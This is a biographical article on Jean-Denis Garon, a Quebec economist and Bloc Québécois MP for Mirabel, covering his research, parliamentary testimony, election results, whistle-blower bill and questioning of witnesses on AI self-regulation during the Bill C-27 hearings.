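# Jean-Denis Garon: economist and Bloc Québécois MP for Mirabel

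## Garon's work as an economist before politics

Jean-Denis Garon (born 1982) is a Canadian economist and politician. Since September 2021 he has been the Bloc Québécois member of the House of Commons for Mirabel, an electoral district north-west of Montreal. He became a vice-chair of the House finance committee in 2025. Before politics he taught economics at ESG UQAM, the management school of the Université du Québec à Montréal, and wrote mostly about taxes, pensions and how governments in a federation share money and tasks.

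The Bloc Québécois is a federal party that runs candidates only in Quebec, defends Quebec's interests in Ottawa and supports Quebec's independence. Quebec has fewer than a quarter of the seats in the House of Commons, so the party cannot hope to govern Canada. In its *FINA Committee Report*, which comments on the budget consultations of early 2020, the party says that defending Quebec's interests has been its guiding principle since its creation.

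Canada's constitution partly determines which matters Quebec controls. The 1867 constitution gives the federal Parliament authority over criminal law, banking, and trade and commerce, among other things, and a 1940 amendment added unemployment insurance. The provinces are responsible for hospitals, schools, and "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts and private law. The division is less clear in practice because Ottawa also sends the provinces large sums every year, some with conditions. Canadians call Ottawa's ability to spend money in provincial fields the federal spending power, and Quebec governments have objected to it for decades. A good part of Garon's academic work deals with this overlap between federal and provincial roles.

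### Early posts and research

Garon worked briefly as an economist at Quebec's finance ministry in 2007 and was a teaching fellow at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, from 2009 to 2012, according to *Jean-Denis Garon*, a short profile in The North Star. The profile also says he was a professor at UQAM for 13 years before entering politics, but counting back from his election in 2021, he would have started in 2008, before the Queen's fellowship. His publications suggest a later start. *Jean-Denis Garon* on IDEAS, a database of economics research, lists a 2013 paper on pensions that he and Pier-André Bouchard St-Amant issued in the Queen's working paper series. If he took a full-time post at UQAM in 2012 or 2013, he had been there eight or nine years when he was elected. Perhaps the 13 years include earlier part-time teaching or the years since the election, but that is a guess.

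Garon's research centres on public finance, the study of how governments tax and spend. Several of his papers deal with self-control, which simple models of saving leave out by assuming that people carry out their plans. If resisting temptation takes effort, a compulsory pension can spare savers that effort as well as shift income towards poorer people. Garon and Bouchard St-Amant worked on the best design for a redistributive pension under those conditions. In 2016 Garon followed this with a paper of his own on the value of funding pensions, which means putting money aside in advance instead of paying each year's pensioners out of that year's contributions. With Alix Masse and Pierre-Carl Michaud, he also studied self-control at health clubs, where people pay for a membership but may not turn up.

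CitEc's *Jean-Denis Garon*, a citation count from late 2024, lists 31 citations, including 18 to the pension design paper and 11 to the one on health clubs. His h-index is 2, meaning that two papers have at least two citations each and no third paper has three. The score is modest but incomplete because, according to IDEAS, the citation project has analysed only a minority of works so far.

Garon's work on federations has drawn less academic notice and is closer to his later politics. His own list, *Publications*, includes a 2013 chapter with Robin Boadway on designing employment insurance in a federation, and a 2021 article with Charles Séguin on environmental taxes when people move towards regions with "rents", the surplus income that comes from owning something scarce, such as oil. He wrote with Alain-G. Gagnon on health care, immigration and manpower training. The last two are areas of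 asymmetry, meaning that one province has powers or agreements that the others lack. He also studied how best to combine income taxes with taxes on goods, and "Gatsby curves", the pattern in which children in more unequal societies tend to move less from their parents' income class. The Gatsby curve study appeared in a journal in 2024, when Garon had been in Parliament for more than two years.

### The lumber study

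In the empirical paper *Going Back to School Takes Time*, Garon, Haeck and Bourassa-Viau (2020) studied whether workers return to school when their industry collapses. This question bears directly on what governments should do for people who lose their jobs.

Economic theory suggests that enrolment should rise when jobs disappear. The main cost of a year at school is often the wage the student gives up, which economists call the opportunity cost, and it falls when there are fewer jobs. Most earlier research had looked at booms rather than downturns. Garon and his colleagues cite several studies on coal, fracking and oil prices, where one concern is that high wages draw young people out of school.

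To study a bust, they looked at Canadian forestry. Between 2007 and 2009, the subprime mortgage crisis, a wave of defaults on risky American home loans, sharply slowed US housebuilding, and Canadian lumber exports to the United States dropped suddenly. Because Canadian forestry workers had done nothing to cause this, economists can treat the episode as a natural experiment, in which an outside event hits one group harder than a similar group, and the second group is used to estimate what would have happened to the first without the event.

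The data cover forestry workers and workers in comparable industries. The outcomes are whether a person worked full-time or part-time, was unemployed or inactive (neither working nor looking for work), or had gone back to school. The basic calculation is a subtraction:

effect of the lumber shock = change among forestry workers − change among comparable workers

The second term is there because these were bad years for almost everybody. Garon and his colleagues estimate that the probability of having a job fell overall by 8.6 percentage points for workers in the primary and secondary sectors (roughly, extracting raw materials and making things). For forestry workers it fell by a further 4.1 points, or about 12.7 in total, and they attribute only the 4.1 points to the lumber shock. This is right only if the probability would have changed by the same amount for both groups without the shock,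 which no one can check directly.

School enrolment did not change for two years. Three to four years after the crisis, it rose by 2.5 percentage points, or about 25 extra students for every thousand workers. The reported p-value for this estimate is 0.083, which means that if the shock had no effect on enrolment, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 8 times in 100. Economists usually want 5 or fewer, so in 2020 the statistical evidence for the result in the paper's title was fairly weak.

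The journal version, *Educational choices and labour market outcomes in times of crisis* (Bourassa-Viau, Garon and Haeck, 2022), came out two years later with somewhat larger estimates of the rise, at 2.9 points overall and 7.8 points among younger people. That fits the earlier version, in which young men accounted for most of the effect.

The authors explain the delay by saying that dropping out is easier than enrolling, and they recommend making it simpler for people who have permanently lost their jobs to get into post-secondary education. Their explanation seems plausible to a point, but they estimated the delay, not its cause. Workers who spent two years hoping that the sawmills would rehire them would show the same delay, and easier enrolment would do less for them. Even on the larger estimate, most forestry workers did not go back to school at all.

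### A book, commissioned reports and commentary

Garon was already writing for a wider public in 2007, the year of his finance ministry job, when he and A. Therrien published *Le prédateur et l'imposteur* ("The Predator and the Impostor"). The 260-page book covers economic policy under Jean Chrétien and Paul Martin, both Liberal prime ministers, and judging by its title, it was almost certainly hostile to them. Martin had been Chrétien's finance minister before becoming prime minister.

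Garon co-wrote two later reports for paying clients. In 2014 he and Dalibor Stevanovic compared the cost of living in Montreal with that in other North American cities. *Publications* lists the client as the "Centrale des Syndicats Nationaux", presumably the Confédération des syndicats nationaux, one of Quebec's big union federations. In 2015 he and Alain Paquet examined how Quebec organises waste collection, for the Conseil des entreprises en technologies environnementales du Québec, an association of environmental companies. Garon lists both as independent expert reports, though the union federation has an interest in what wages will buy and the environmental companies have an interest in who gets to collect the waste.

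He also had a role at CIRANO, a Montreal research centre that several universities share. CIRANO's *Jean-Denis Garon invited to testify before the House of Commons’ Standing Committee* (2020) describes him as main researcher for its theme on economic and fiscal policy. At CIRANO that year, he and Julien Martin proposed ways to tax multinationals more fairly during the pandemic, and both were part of a team of seven that wrote a paper for Quebec's finance ministry on reviving the province's economy afterward. Garon also worked with another group on a study of what makes the Laurentides region, which includes Mirabel, attractive.

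Alongside his teaching, Garon was a commentator and columnist for several outlets of Québecor, a large Quebec media company, and for the radio stations FM93 and CKOI, according to The North Star.

### The testimony of June 2020

On 4 June 2020 Garon appeared by video link before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, which was studying the government's response to COVID-19. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2020) show that he appeared as an individual, on a panel of seven about the economic and fiscal outlook. The government was then paying the Canada Emergency Response Benefit at $2,000 a month. Another witness, Jack Mintz of the University of Calgary, cited a forecast of a $250 billion federal deficit.

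In his opening statement, recorded in *Evidence of meeting #34 for Finance in the 43rd Parliament, 1st session* on openparliament.ca, Garon called the public debt large but sustainable for the moment. He said Canada could afford a big deficit that year, but he worried about what would come next. The CERB had moved cash to people quickly but with almost no conditions, and he thought it interfered with the wages paid by provinces in health care and by private employers, for instance on Quebec farms. If a government wants to fight unemployment, he said, "we must be careful not to subsidize it". He said some groups would need help for months or even years. For everyone else, he wanted a reformed employment insurance program to replace the CERB, and he said Ottawa should start preparing people for the change as soon as possible.

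He then argued that employment insurance should pay for more training, in partnership with the provinces, because the longer the economy stayed on pause, the more people would slide into long-term unemployment, with lasting damage to their careers. Garon added that colleagues in international trade expected some production to return from abroad. Artificial intelligence, robotics and home automation would be part of that return, he said, and Canada needed a major national training effort to be ready. The statement did not mention the lumber study, which points to a possible problem with this plan. If laid-off workers take three years to enrol, money for courses may go unspent at first unless enrolling also gets easier.

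The third theme was the provinces. Garon wanted higher federal health transfers, at least in the short term. He also suggested that Ottawa consider an immediate payment to every province, for example at a flat rate per resident. This would move part of the provinces' debt onto the federal books, and he argued that Ottawa had more means to act than many provinces did. He did not want new programs that relied on the federal spending power. He said that the provinces were on the front lines and that Ottawa should treat them as full partners.

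Armine Yalnizyan, an economist on the same panel, told the committee that federal debt was the cheapest and safest kind in the country, which supports Garon's case for moving the debt. Another panellist, Jeremy Kronick of the C.D. Howe Institute, a think tank, reported that the extra interest provinces paid had jumped in March but had returned to more normal levels by mid-April, after the Bank of Canada announced that it would buy their bonds. The provinces' trouble with lenders was therefore no longer serious enough to make the transfer urgent. The longer-run argument, that provinces carry the cost of health care with weaker finances, doesn't depend on those borrowing conditions.

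Garon himself made a looser comparison when answering Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc member. He said that the major federal transfers, counted per person and without infrastructure, came to roughly the amount of the CERB, and to much less in provinces that receive no equalization (federal payments to provinces with weaker tax bases). He gave no time period in the answer on openparliament.ca. Each recipient got the CERB monthly, while governments normally count transfers by the year and across all residents, so it is hard to know what to conclude from the comparison.

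Ste-Marie had asked whether the debt stood in the way of such transfers. Garon agreed with Mintz that the burden was significant, but said that dwelling on it during the crisis was like checking the roof shingles while the house burned down, and that it was the wrong time for very short-term budget rules. They disagreed less than this suggests, since Mintz had proposed that the committee study such rules in the coming months and had said he did not mean them for that year.

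Garon acknowledged that he had "a Quebec bias because I study the Quebec situation a lot". Under Quebec's agreement on workforce training, the province runs the programs and Ottawa transfers the money. He said such agreements took a long time to negotiate and usually ended up about where they had started, with some accountability and no very strict conditions. He called training in a crisis an excellent test of how Canadian federalism works.

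Garon also openly acknowledged how little economists knew. He had favoured wage subsidies from the start of the crisis, but designing them fairly for each industry required knowing which sectors had stopped and where. Nobody had that information, and lobbyists were asking for help. He wanted the government to collect and share it before choosing which sectors to prioritize.

Near the end, Ste-Marie asked about research and development. Garon said that Canada was not among the G20 leaders in R&D investment and ought to reinvest in productivity. He then raised western Canada's oil industry, where a good deal of past research money had gone. He asked whether short-term growth through oil was really a way of thinking about future generations, and told the committee that "asking the question is part of the answer."

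## Elections in Mirabel and work in the House of Commons

Garon won a seat in the House in 2021, fifteen months after testifying to the finance committee as an economist. Simon Marcil had represented Mirabel for the Bloc since 2015, except for part of 2018, when he sat with a breakaway group. Marcil did not run in 2021, and Garon ran in his place. By March of that year, Garon was telling the local press that the riding (electoral district) resembled him.

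Mirabel was a fairly safe seat when Garon ran to succeed Marcil. Marcil had won it by only 837 votes in 2015, but in 2019 he took 51.1% of the vote and finished 26.2 points ahead of the Liberals, according to Global News (2021). On 20 September 2021, Garon won with 29,376 votes, nearly twice as many as the Liberal candidate, François Loza.

The election of 28 April 2025 was closer. Garon took 22,494 votes (39.91%) against 18,796 (33.35%) for the Liberal Robert Fleming. His share fell about 6.6 points from the 46.5% he won in 2021. The published results show a fall of 5.91 points because they compare 2025 with Elections Canada's estimate of how people within the riding's new boundaries voted in 2021. Between the two elections, the riding lost Saint-Colomban and Sainte-Anne-des-Plaines and gained part of Saint-Eustache.

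| | 2021, as counted | 2021, on the new boundaries | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois | 29,376 (46.5%) | 22,259 (45.82%) | 22,494 (39.91%) |
| Liberal | 14,842 (23.5%) | 11,847 (24.39%) | 18,796 (33.35%) |
| Conservative | 8,510 (13.5%) | 6,466 (13.31%) | 12,544 (22.26%) |
| All valid votes | 63,112 | 48,580 | 56,359 |

Garon gained 235 votes on the new boundaries. His share fell because almost 8,000 more people cast valid votes and the Liberals and Conservatives together gained about 13,000. The totals don't show which voters switched parties, so Garon may have lost some supporters and gained others.

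### Revenue critic and "green equalization"

In October 2021 the Bloc made Garon its critic for national revenue, green finance and green equalization. A critic is the member who speaks for an opposition party on a subject and follows the work of the minister responsible for it. The minister of national revenue is in charge of the federal tax agency.

Ordinary equalization starts from what each province could raise per resident if it taxed at average rates. Leaving aside some adjustments, such as those for natural resources, the calculation for a province below the average is:

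payment per resident = average across the provinces − what this province could raise

If the average were $10,000 and a province could raise only $9,000, Ottawa would pay it $1,000 per resident. The money comes from general federal revenue, so richer provinces do not pay poorer ones directly.

The Bloc's green version, on which the party campaigned in 2019, would tie payments to greenhouse gas emissions instead. Provinces with above-average emissions per resident would face a carbon tax, and the proceeds would go to provinces below the average. Quebec would gain because it gets most of its electricity from dams, while Alberta and Saskatchewan, which produce oil and gas, would pay. The plan rests on the sound economic idea that polluters should bear the cost of pollution, but it would also reward Quebec for having large rivers. Garon had also written academic work on environmental taxes with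 Charles Séguin.

By November 2026 he was the party's finance spokesperson, according to L'Éveil's *Budget fédéral* (2026).

### Committee work

Garon joined his first committee, on the scrutiny of regulations, in December 2021 and was a vice-chair from 4 April 2022 to 12 February 2024, according to *Roles*, the House of Commons' official list of his posts. The committee, which includes senators as well as members of the House, checks whether the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under existing laws are authorized by those laws and respect basic rights. It does not judge whether the policies are good. In early 2024 Garon moved to the industry committee, also as a vice-chair.

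After the 2025 election, Garon joined the finance committee, which has more political weight. It holds hearings before each budget, examines tax and spending bills, and questions the finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Canada. Its vice-chairs preside when the chair is away, according to the Government of Canada's *House Standing Committee on Finance (May 31, 2024)* (2024). The rules reserve the second vice-chair's post for an opposition party other than the largest one, and in 2025 the Bloc was the only recognized party that qualified. The Liberal Ryan Turnbull nominated Garon and called him "a fantastic partner", as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #1 for Finance in the 45th Parliament, 1st session*.

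On 17 September 2025 Garon moved that the committee ask the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to appear within a week. The committee normally receives recommendations from groups over the summer, hears from them in the fall, and reports in time for a spring budget. In 2025 there was no spring budget, and the government had announced one for 4 November. Garon argued that the committee could not plan its hearings until it knew whether another budget would follow in the spring, and that hurried hearings would waste witnesses' time because the minister had almost finished writing the November budget. He compared the government to a guest who arrives five hours late and expects thanks for phoning ten minutes ahead. He also complained that he had worked with Turnbull for ten months on Bill C-27, the privacy and artificial intelligence bill, without progress.

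Turnbull replied that ministers still had decisions to make and that 940 submissions were waiting. He could not see how delaying hearings would help the people who wanted to be heard. The meeting ended without a vote (House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance, *Evidence*, 2025). Champagne appeared on 6 October, twelve days after Garon's deadline. Another Liberal, Carlos Leitão, had guessed that the next budget would come between February and April 2026, but it came in the autumn. Garon was right that the timetable was unsettled, but this was a weaker reason for delaying hearings on the budget that did have a date.

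In January 2026 Garon pressed finance department officials on whether they had found a way to keep the modernized rules for Desjardins, Quebec's large financial co-operative, from differing too much from those for other co-operatives.

On 23 February 2026, the committee went through Bill C-15, which put parts of the November budget into law. Garon proposed adding phosphate to a list of minerals in the bill's tax credit provisions. Leitão refused at first, saying that phosphate went mainly into fertilizer. Garon answered that other listed minerals also had several uses, and that the big phosphate projects, mostly in Quebec, would serve the energy transition almost exclusively. Within minutes Leitão changed his mind and the committee accepted the amendment, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *Evidence* (2026).

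Garon also asked for recorded votes on three clauses repealing Canada's digital services tax on large technology companies. Each clause passed 8 to 1. The one vote against was presumably his, which would fit his earlier work on taxing multinationals.

He had less success opposing the bill's special expropriation rules for Alto, a planned high-speed rail line that may cross farmland in Mirabel. Ottawa took a huge area of farmland there for an airport in 1969 and later sold most of it back. Garon said the Bloc supported a modern train but that the new rules would create "second-class citizens", because people along the route would have weaker rights than anyone else facing a federal expropriation. He gave the example of a local farmer who had lost his barn and cows in a fire. He said that under the bill, a farmer in that position could not rebuild if even a small piece of the land lay in the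 train's path.

The usual reason for restricting construction is to stop owners from building something expensive just to raise the price the government must pay. Replacing a burnt barn carries little risk of that, so the exception Garon wanted seems reasonable. Leitão offered compromise wording, but the committee did not adopt it. The committee's list of adopted changes, in *Bill C-15, An Act to implement certain provisions of the budget* (2026), includes one on phosphate but none to the rail clause.

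Garon raised expropriation again in November 2026, when he responded to the next budget. He told L'Éveil that he had never seen a budget received so badly and coldly since he entered politics. Quebec's government, several union federations and a small-business group had severe reservations about it, though the province's main employers' council welcomed some of its investment measures. Garon criticized the $62.3 billion deficit forecast for 2026–27 and the way Ottawa separates investment from day-to-day spending.

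Health transfers were another point of disagreement. After 2027–28, their minimum yearly growth will fall from 5% to 3%. Over five years, $100 of transfers would grow to at least $128 under the old minimum and at least $116 under the new one. Quebec had also asked for about $690 million for receiving asylum seekers. It wanted compensation, too, for a federal business tax deduction that could cost the province $1 billion if it adopts the same rule. Meeting these demands would widen the deficit that Garon was criticizing, unless Ottawa cut other spending or raised taxes.

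### The whistle-blower bill

A Bloc critic can do little more than object, question and amend. A private member's bill, which is one introduced by a member who is not a minister, is a rare chance to propose a law. Garon used his for Bill C-290, on public servants who report wrongdoing.

In April 2023, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates that the idea came from calls and emails he received soon after his election. Public servants told him they had seen wrongdoing but would not report it themselves, because they knew people whose careers and health had suffered after doing so. He said that in academia, "which is where I come from, expertise is valued", and that he had expected the government to treat witnesses of wrongdoing as experts too (*Evidence*, 2023).

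A law already existed to protect public servants who report wrongdoing. It grew out of the sponsorship scandal, in which Ottawa paid advertising agencies to promote federalism in Quebec after the 1995 independence referendum, sometimes for work they never did. Since 2007 an independent commissioner has investigated wrongdoing in the federal public sector. Public servants who suffer reprisals, such as a demotion, complain to the same commissioner, who can send the case to a special tribunal. If the commissioner declines, they can only go to the Federal Court at their own expense.

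By September 2024 the commissioner's office had found only 21 cases of wrongdoing or matters needing correction, and the tribunal had received nine reprisal cases without finding a reprisal in any of them. Senator Pierre Dalphond (2024) gave these figures in *Public Sector Integrity Bill*, when he presented C-290 to the Senate. He also cited a 2021 comparison of some 50 whistle-blower laws, in which Canada's met one of 20 recommended practices and the European Union's directive met 16, though a checklist cannot measure how well a law works. The accounts Garon heard suggest that many people never complained, although reprisals might also have been rare.

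The main changes, as Dalphond described them, were these:

| | Existing law | Bill C-290 |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanagement that counts as wrongdoing | Only "gross" mismanagement | Any mismanagement |
| Superiors who can receive a protected report | The immediate supervisor | Any superior, up to the deputy minister |
| Time limit for a reprisal complaint | 60 days | One year |
| Way to the tribunal | Through the commissioner | Directly, if the commissioner declines |
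| Penalties for reprisals | $2,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 and $100,000 |

The bill would also have added abuse of authority and political or foreign interference to the definition of wrongdoing, and required Parliament to review the law every five years. The Auditor General would have handled complaints about the commissioner's office. Garon mistakenly said in committee that public servants had 60 days to report wrongdoing after witnessing it. The 60-day limit applies to complaints about reprisals.

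Much of this came from a 2017 report by the same committee, which the government had not acted on. Garon left out parts of it because of the royal recommendation, a rule under which only the government can propose new public spending. He could not, for example, propose paying whistle-blowers' legal fees, which he said could reach a million dollars in a case that went to the Supreme Court. Gord Johns of the New Democratic Party asked why the bill did not require employers to prove that a punishment was not a reprisal. Garon said he would welcome such a rule if the committee wanted it.

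The Liberal Greg Fergus objected that the bill would let people pursue the same complaint through several channels, such as a union grievance as well as the commissioner. Garon agreed that the bill needed amendments, but said that the law should set minimum standards whatever a collective agreement provides. Fergus also worried that dropping the requirement of good faith would invite frivolous or malicious reports. A Mr. Roche, who appeared with Garon, replied that investigators should judge the facts and not the motive. His reply is convincing about motive, since a public servant with a grudge can still be right about a fraud, but it doesn't address the work of checking reports that turn out to be false.

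That cost became the more serious problem. The commissioner's office was assessing 38 reports of wrongdoing in August 2022 and 140 two years later, while its budget had barely kept up with inflation. Dalphond told the Senate that the commissioner supported the bill and expected more complaints, though not a flood of them. The commissioner also said she would need more money, which an opposition member's bill could not provide.

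Bill C-290 passed second reading in the House by 172 to 0 in February 2023, with only about half the members voting, and the committee then amended it. In October 2023 the Speaker ruled that the amended bill no longer needed a royal recommendation, which allowed a final vote. The House passed it by 328 to 0 on 31 January 2024, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-290, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, and the prime minister voted for it.

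The bill reached the Senate six days later, but Dalphond did not open the second-reading debate until 17 September. It was still at second reading when the session ended in January 2025, and it never became law, as openparliament.ca's *Public Sector Integrity Act* shows. The Senate deals with government bills first, so even a unanimous vote in the House gave Garon's bill no priority there.

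## Questions on industry self-regulation in the Bill C-27 study

A few hours after the House passed Garon's whistle-blower bill on 31 January 2024, the industry committee elected him its second vice-chair. He had joined the committee two days earlier, replacing Sébastien Lemire, another Bloc member. The House of Commons lists Lemire as a member and vice-chair until 29 January, when he moved to the committee on Indigenous and northern affairs. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2023) lists Lemire as the Bloc's critic for innovation, science and industry a year earlier. The House's lists leave out party critics, so they don't show whether Garon also took over that role.

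Garon joined the study of Bill C-27 late. The government had introduced the bill in June 2022, and the House of Commons had sent it to its Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in April 2023. The committee's *Evidence Number 099* (2023) shows that it was already "resuming consideration" of the bill on 28 November 2023. At his first three hearings as vice-chair, Garon kept returning to whether AI companies could regulate themselves by setting their own rules or accepting voluntary ones, with no legal penalty for breaking them.

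### What the bill would have done

Bill C-27 combined three proposed laws. The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the existing rules on how companies handle personal information. Another act would have created a tribunal to hear privacy appeals and impose fines. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA.

AIDA's main duties concerned "high-impact" systems. A company would first have had to work out whether its system qualified. If it did, the company would have had to look for risks of harm or biased results, reduce them, check that its measures worked, and publish a plain description of the system. The industry minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit or stopped the use of a dangerous system. An AI and data commissioner in the minister's department would have helped with enforcement. For the worst offences, fines could have reached 5%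 of a company's worldwide revenue. An Amazon witness later said she knew of no jurisdiction with such stringent penalties, although the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023, allowed fines of up to 7%.

The original bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so members would have voted on the duties without knowing who would bear them. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, proposed amendments in late 2023, including in a letter of 28 November. They added a list of high-impact uses, including hiring, health care, policing, and the ranking and moderation of online content. They also added duties for general-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

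Witnesses and members disagreed about whether this helped. Rick Perkins, a Conservative, thought "general purpose" covered just about everything, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. At a later hearing he gave the example of a company in his riding that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics professor at the University of Toronto, told the committee on 29 January that moving requirements from regulations into the law itself would make them harder to update, according to the House of Commons transcript.

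### 31 January: anonymous data and antitrust law

Garon first questioned Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Papernot had warned that the privacy part of the bill relied too much on de-identification, the removal or replacement of details that identify people. He described how the Australian state of Victoria released public transit records after swapping each card number for a random one. Researchers recognized their own trips, worked out their colleagues' random numbers, and could then look up all of those colleagues' other trips, including visits to the doctor.

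Garon said that economists and statisticians had anonymized data long before AI by adding noise, and that a regression on the noisy data gives the same result. This is slightly overstated, since noise in an explanatory variable usually pulls the estimated effect towards zero. He then asked whether broader regulations should define which methods count as anonymization, because technology moves faster than legislation. The bill's definition referred to "generally accepted best practices", which already left some room for change, but Garon believed that the bill listed approved methods.

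Papernot's objection went deeper, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 107* (2024). He said that no method could make a dataset truly anonymous, because nobody can know what an attacker already knows about the people in it. He wanted the law to allow for protection in the analysis instead. His example was differential privacy, which in its basic form adds enough randomness to the results to guarantee that:

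chance of any result with your record included ≤ e^ε × chance of that result without it

The same limit applies with the two cases swapped. The analyst chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including your record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, whatever an attacker already knows about you.

Garon then asked what he called a very naive question, whether Papernot would suggest putting the face of a child born the next morning on the internet under the current regulations. Papernot said no. Garon took this as a clear message about how much confidence an expert had in those rules. But the one-word answer was about existing law, and many parents would give it for reasons unrelated to regulation. When Garon asked whether amending C-27 would be a waste of time, Papernot said the bill could of course be improved.

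Later that evening Garon turned to Vass Bednar, who ran a public policy program at McMaster University. He said that industries in the 19th and 20th centuries had praised the unregulated market, and that the resulting huge fortunes, monopolies and abuses of consumers had led to consumer protection laws and antitrust laws, which restrict monopolies and price-fixing. He added that he had the impression AI needed "a framework for the market to work". He then asked Bednar whether the industry should regulate itself, and whether regulating AI was now as important as antitrust law had once been.

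Bednar answered that she was "not in favour of prolonged self-regulation". She blamed much of the lack of rules on "permissionless innovation", an American approach of the late 1990s, and said it was time for Canada to set formal standards. Garon, short of time, interrupted to ask whether C-27 was too permissive about self-regulation. Bednar didn't think so. She said that such a massive law prevents pure self-regulation because complying with it costs companies money (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*). But she limited her conclusion to privacy and the use of data, so Garon did not get a clear answer about AIDA. She also did not say whether she accepted the comparison with antitrust.

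The comparison is only partly convincing. Antitrust law deals with companies that have too much power over a market, while AIDA dealt mainly with harm from particular systems, which small companies can also cause. Consumer protection law, which Garon also mentioned, is a closer match. But market power did come up that evening, when Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, said that only three or four companies had the means to develop large language models. His point supports acting early, as does Bednar's warning that when law lags behind, doubtful business practices become normal and harder for governments to challenge.

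Big companies can also use regulation to protect themselves, a danger that Garon's history left out. Ryan Williams, a Conservative, reminded Bednar that an earlier witness had accused established businesses of trying to shape rules around their own products to keep competitors out. Clement's figures make that worry more concrete. By his count, the minister's department held 223 meetings about the bill with businesses, including 36 with American technology giants, and only nine with Canadian civil society groups.

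### 5 February: deepfakes, drugs and free riders

The witnesses on 5 February included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Catherine Régis, who works on health law and AI. Both were professors at the Université de Montréal and wanted Parliament to pass an AI law soon. They appeared by video, and Garon asked what assurance he had that it was really Bengio on the screen.

Bengio said the law should require services such as Zoom and social media platforms to state whether content came from a computer or a person. Garon brought up scams that imitate a relative's voice to fool grandparents, and asked whether C-27 covered them. Bengio passed the question to Régis, who said that the minister's recent amendments reflected a wish to have AI-generated content identified, and that she supported this.

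Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, then pointed out that a scammer won't label the call. Bengio conceded that the bill would not stop criminals from using systems built abroad. He thought it would force legitimate Canadian companies to protect their systems from theft, and he suggested that cameras and recorders could add an encrypted signature to genuine recordings. Such signatures seem a better answer than labelling to Garon's concern about grandparents, since they don't depend on the honesty of the person making the fake, but nearly everyone would need the new equipment.

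Garon next asked about Bengio's proposal for a registry, under which companies with systems above a certain level of capability would have to report their safety measures and assessments to the government. Garon compared this with medicine, where a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks before selling it. He asked whether Bengio was treating AI as a public health issue. Bengio agreed with the comparison and added bridges, trains and meat processing as further examples. He said computing had not been subject to such rules in the past because people thought it would not affect society much.

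The comparison fits Bengio's eventual goal better than his first step. A drug regulator can refuse approval, while Bengio's registry would start by collecting information that a regulator could use to write requirements for later permits. He proposed to begin with the American threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 108* (2024) records him as saying operations "per second", but the American rule counted the total used to train a system. Most AI, including the clam sorter, would fall far below that threshold.

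Some people had told the committee that the industry could regulate itself and that a voluntary approach could work. Garon responded with his clearest statement of opinion at these hearings: "Personally, I'm not inclined to put a lot of faith in that approach." He also asked, in a plainly leading question, whether self-regulation encouraged "illicit actors" to free-ride on the companies that behaved well.

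Economists call this the free-rider problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful testing costs each AI company $10 million a year, and that public trust in AI is worth $15 million a year to each of them as long as most companies test. A company that tests gains $5 million overall, while one that skips testing gains the full $15 million if most others still test. Every company has the same incentive to skip testing, and if enough of them do, the trust disappears and none of them benefits. A law can remove that incentive if the expected fine for skipping tests (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is more than $10 million.

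Bengio accepted part of the argument. He said self-regulation could be a good intermediate step because companies can agree on standards quickly, whereas he expected enforcement under AIDA to take about two years to begin. But some companies would cut corners, he said, unless the same mandatory rules applied to all. Such rules would address both Garon's concern about cheats who live off other companies' good name and Bengio's main worry, which was that companies that want to behave well but face rivals with lower costs have to do "as bad as the worst guy in the class".

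Régis also said self-regulation was inadequate and that the law should be one tool alongside ethical and technical standards. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party had worked on a right-to-repair law for cars that ended as a voluntary agreement. He told the committee that some companies, including Tesla until recently, had refused to sign it.

Garon asked Régis whether Canada was big enough to regulate the industry. Many Canadians think of their country as a major G7 power, he said, but its economy is relatively small. She answered that Canada had less clout than China or the United States but still mattered because of its research and its role in founding the Global Partnership on AI, and that clear rules at home would give it credibility. This is a fair answer about influence in international talks, but it is less relevant to whether large foreign companies would obey Canadian rules.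 Meta had already removed news from its platforms in Canada rather than accept the terms of the federal Online News Act, and two days after this exchange its representative said that strict AI rules might keep certain products out of the country.

In his second turn, Garon said that when he was young, television stopped for advertisements and everyone knew that somebody was trying to sell them something. He found persuasion by algorithm harder to recognize, and said that even highly educated people could not understand the fine print they agreed to. He asked Régis whether consenting had become harder, how consent could be improved, and whether the bill could help.

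Régis agreed that persuading people was easier than ever, and she worried especially about children and democracy. She suggested more work on consumer protection, partly at the provincial level, and teaching people to think critically about AI, but she did not propose an amendment. Bengio wanted to bar companies from developing AI that can influence people better than a human could. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, questioned relying on consent at all. He said people cannot meaningfully agree to most uses of their data because they cannot foresee what AI will infer from it. If he is right, clearer fine print would not solve the problem Garon described. Cofone preferred duties that apply regardless of consent, such as collecting less data.

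### 7 February: the companies answer

Two days later Garon could put the question to witnesses from Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft. All four companies said the government had not consulted them before introducing the bill. They generally wanted a narrower definition of high-impact systems, and Amazon and Microsoft objected to the criminal penalties. Amanda Craig of Microsoft complained that AIDA would apply the same rules to AI that decides on mortgages and AI that plans delivery routes.

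Garon began by saying that he liked and used the companies' products, especially as someone who was always getting lost while driving. He then asked whether it was normal for elected legislators, who have to protect the public, to define high risk differently from the industry. Nicole Foster of Amazon called this "perfectly legitimate" but argued that the definition should take cost into account. She said that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars and that a small company should not have to pay for one that isn't needed.

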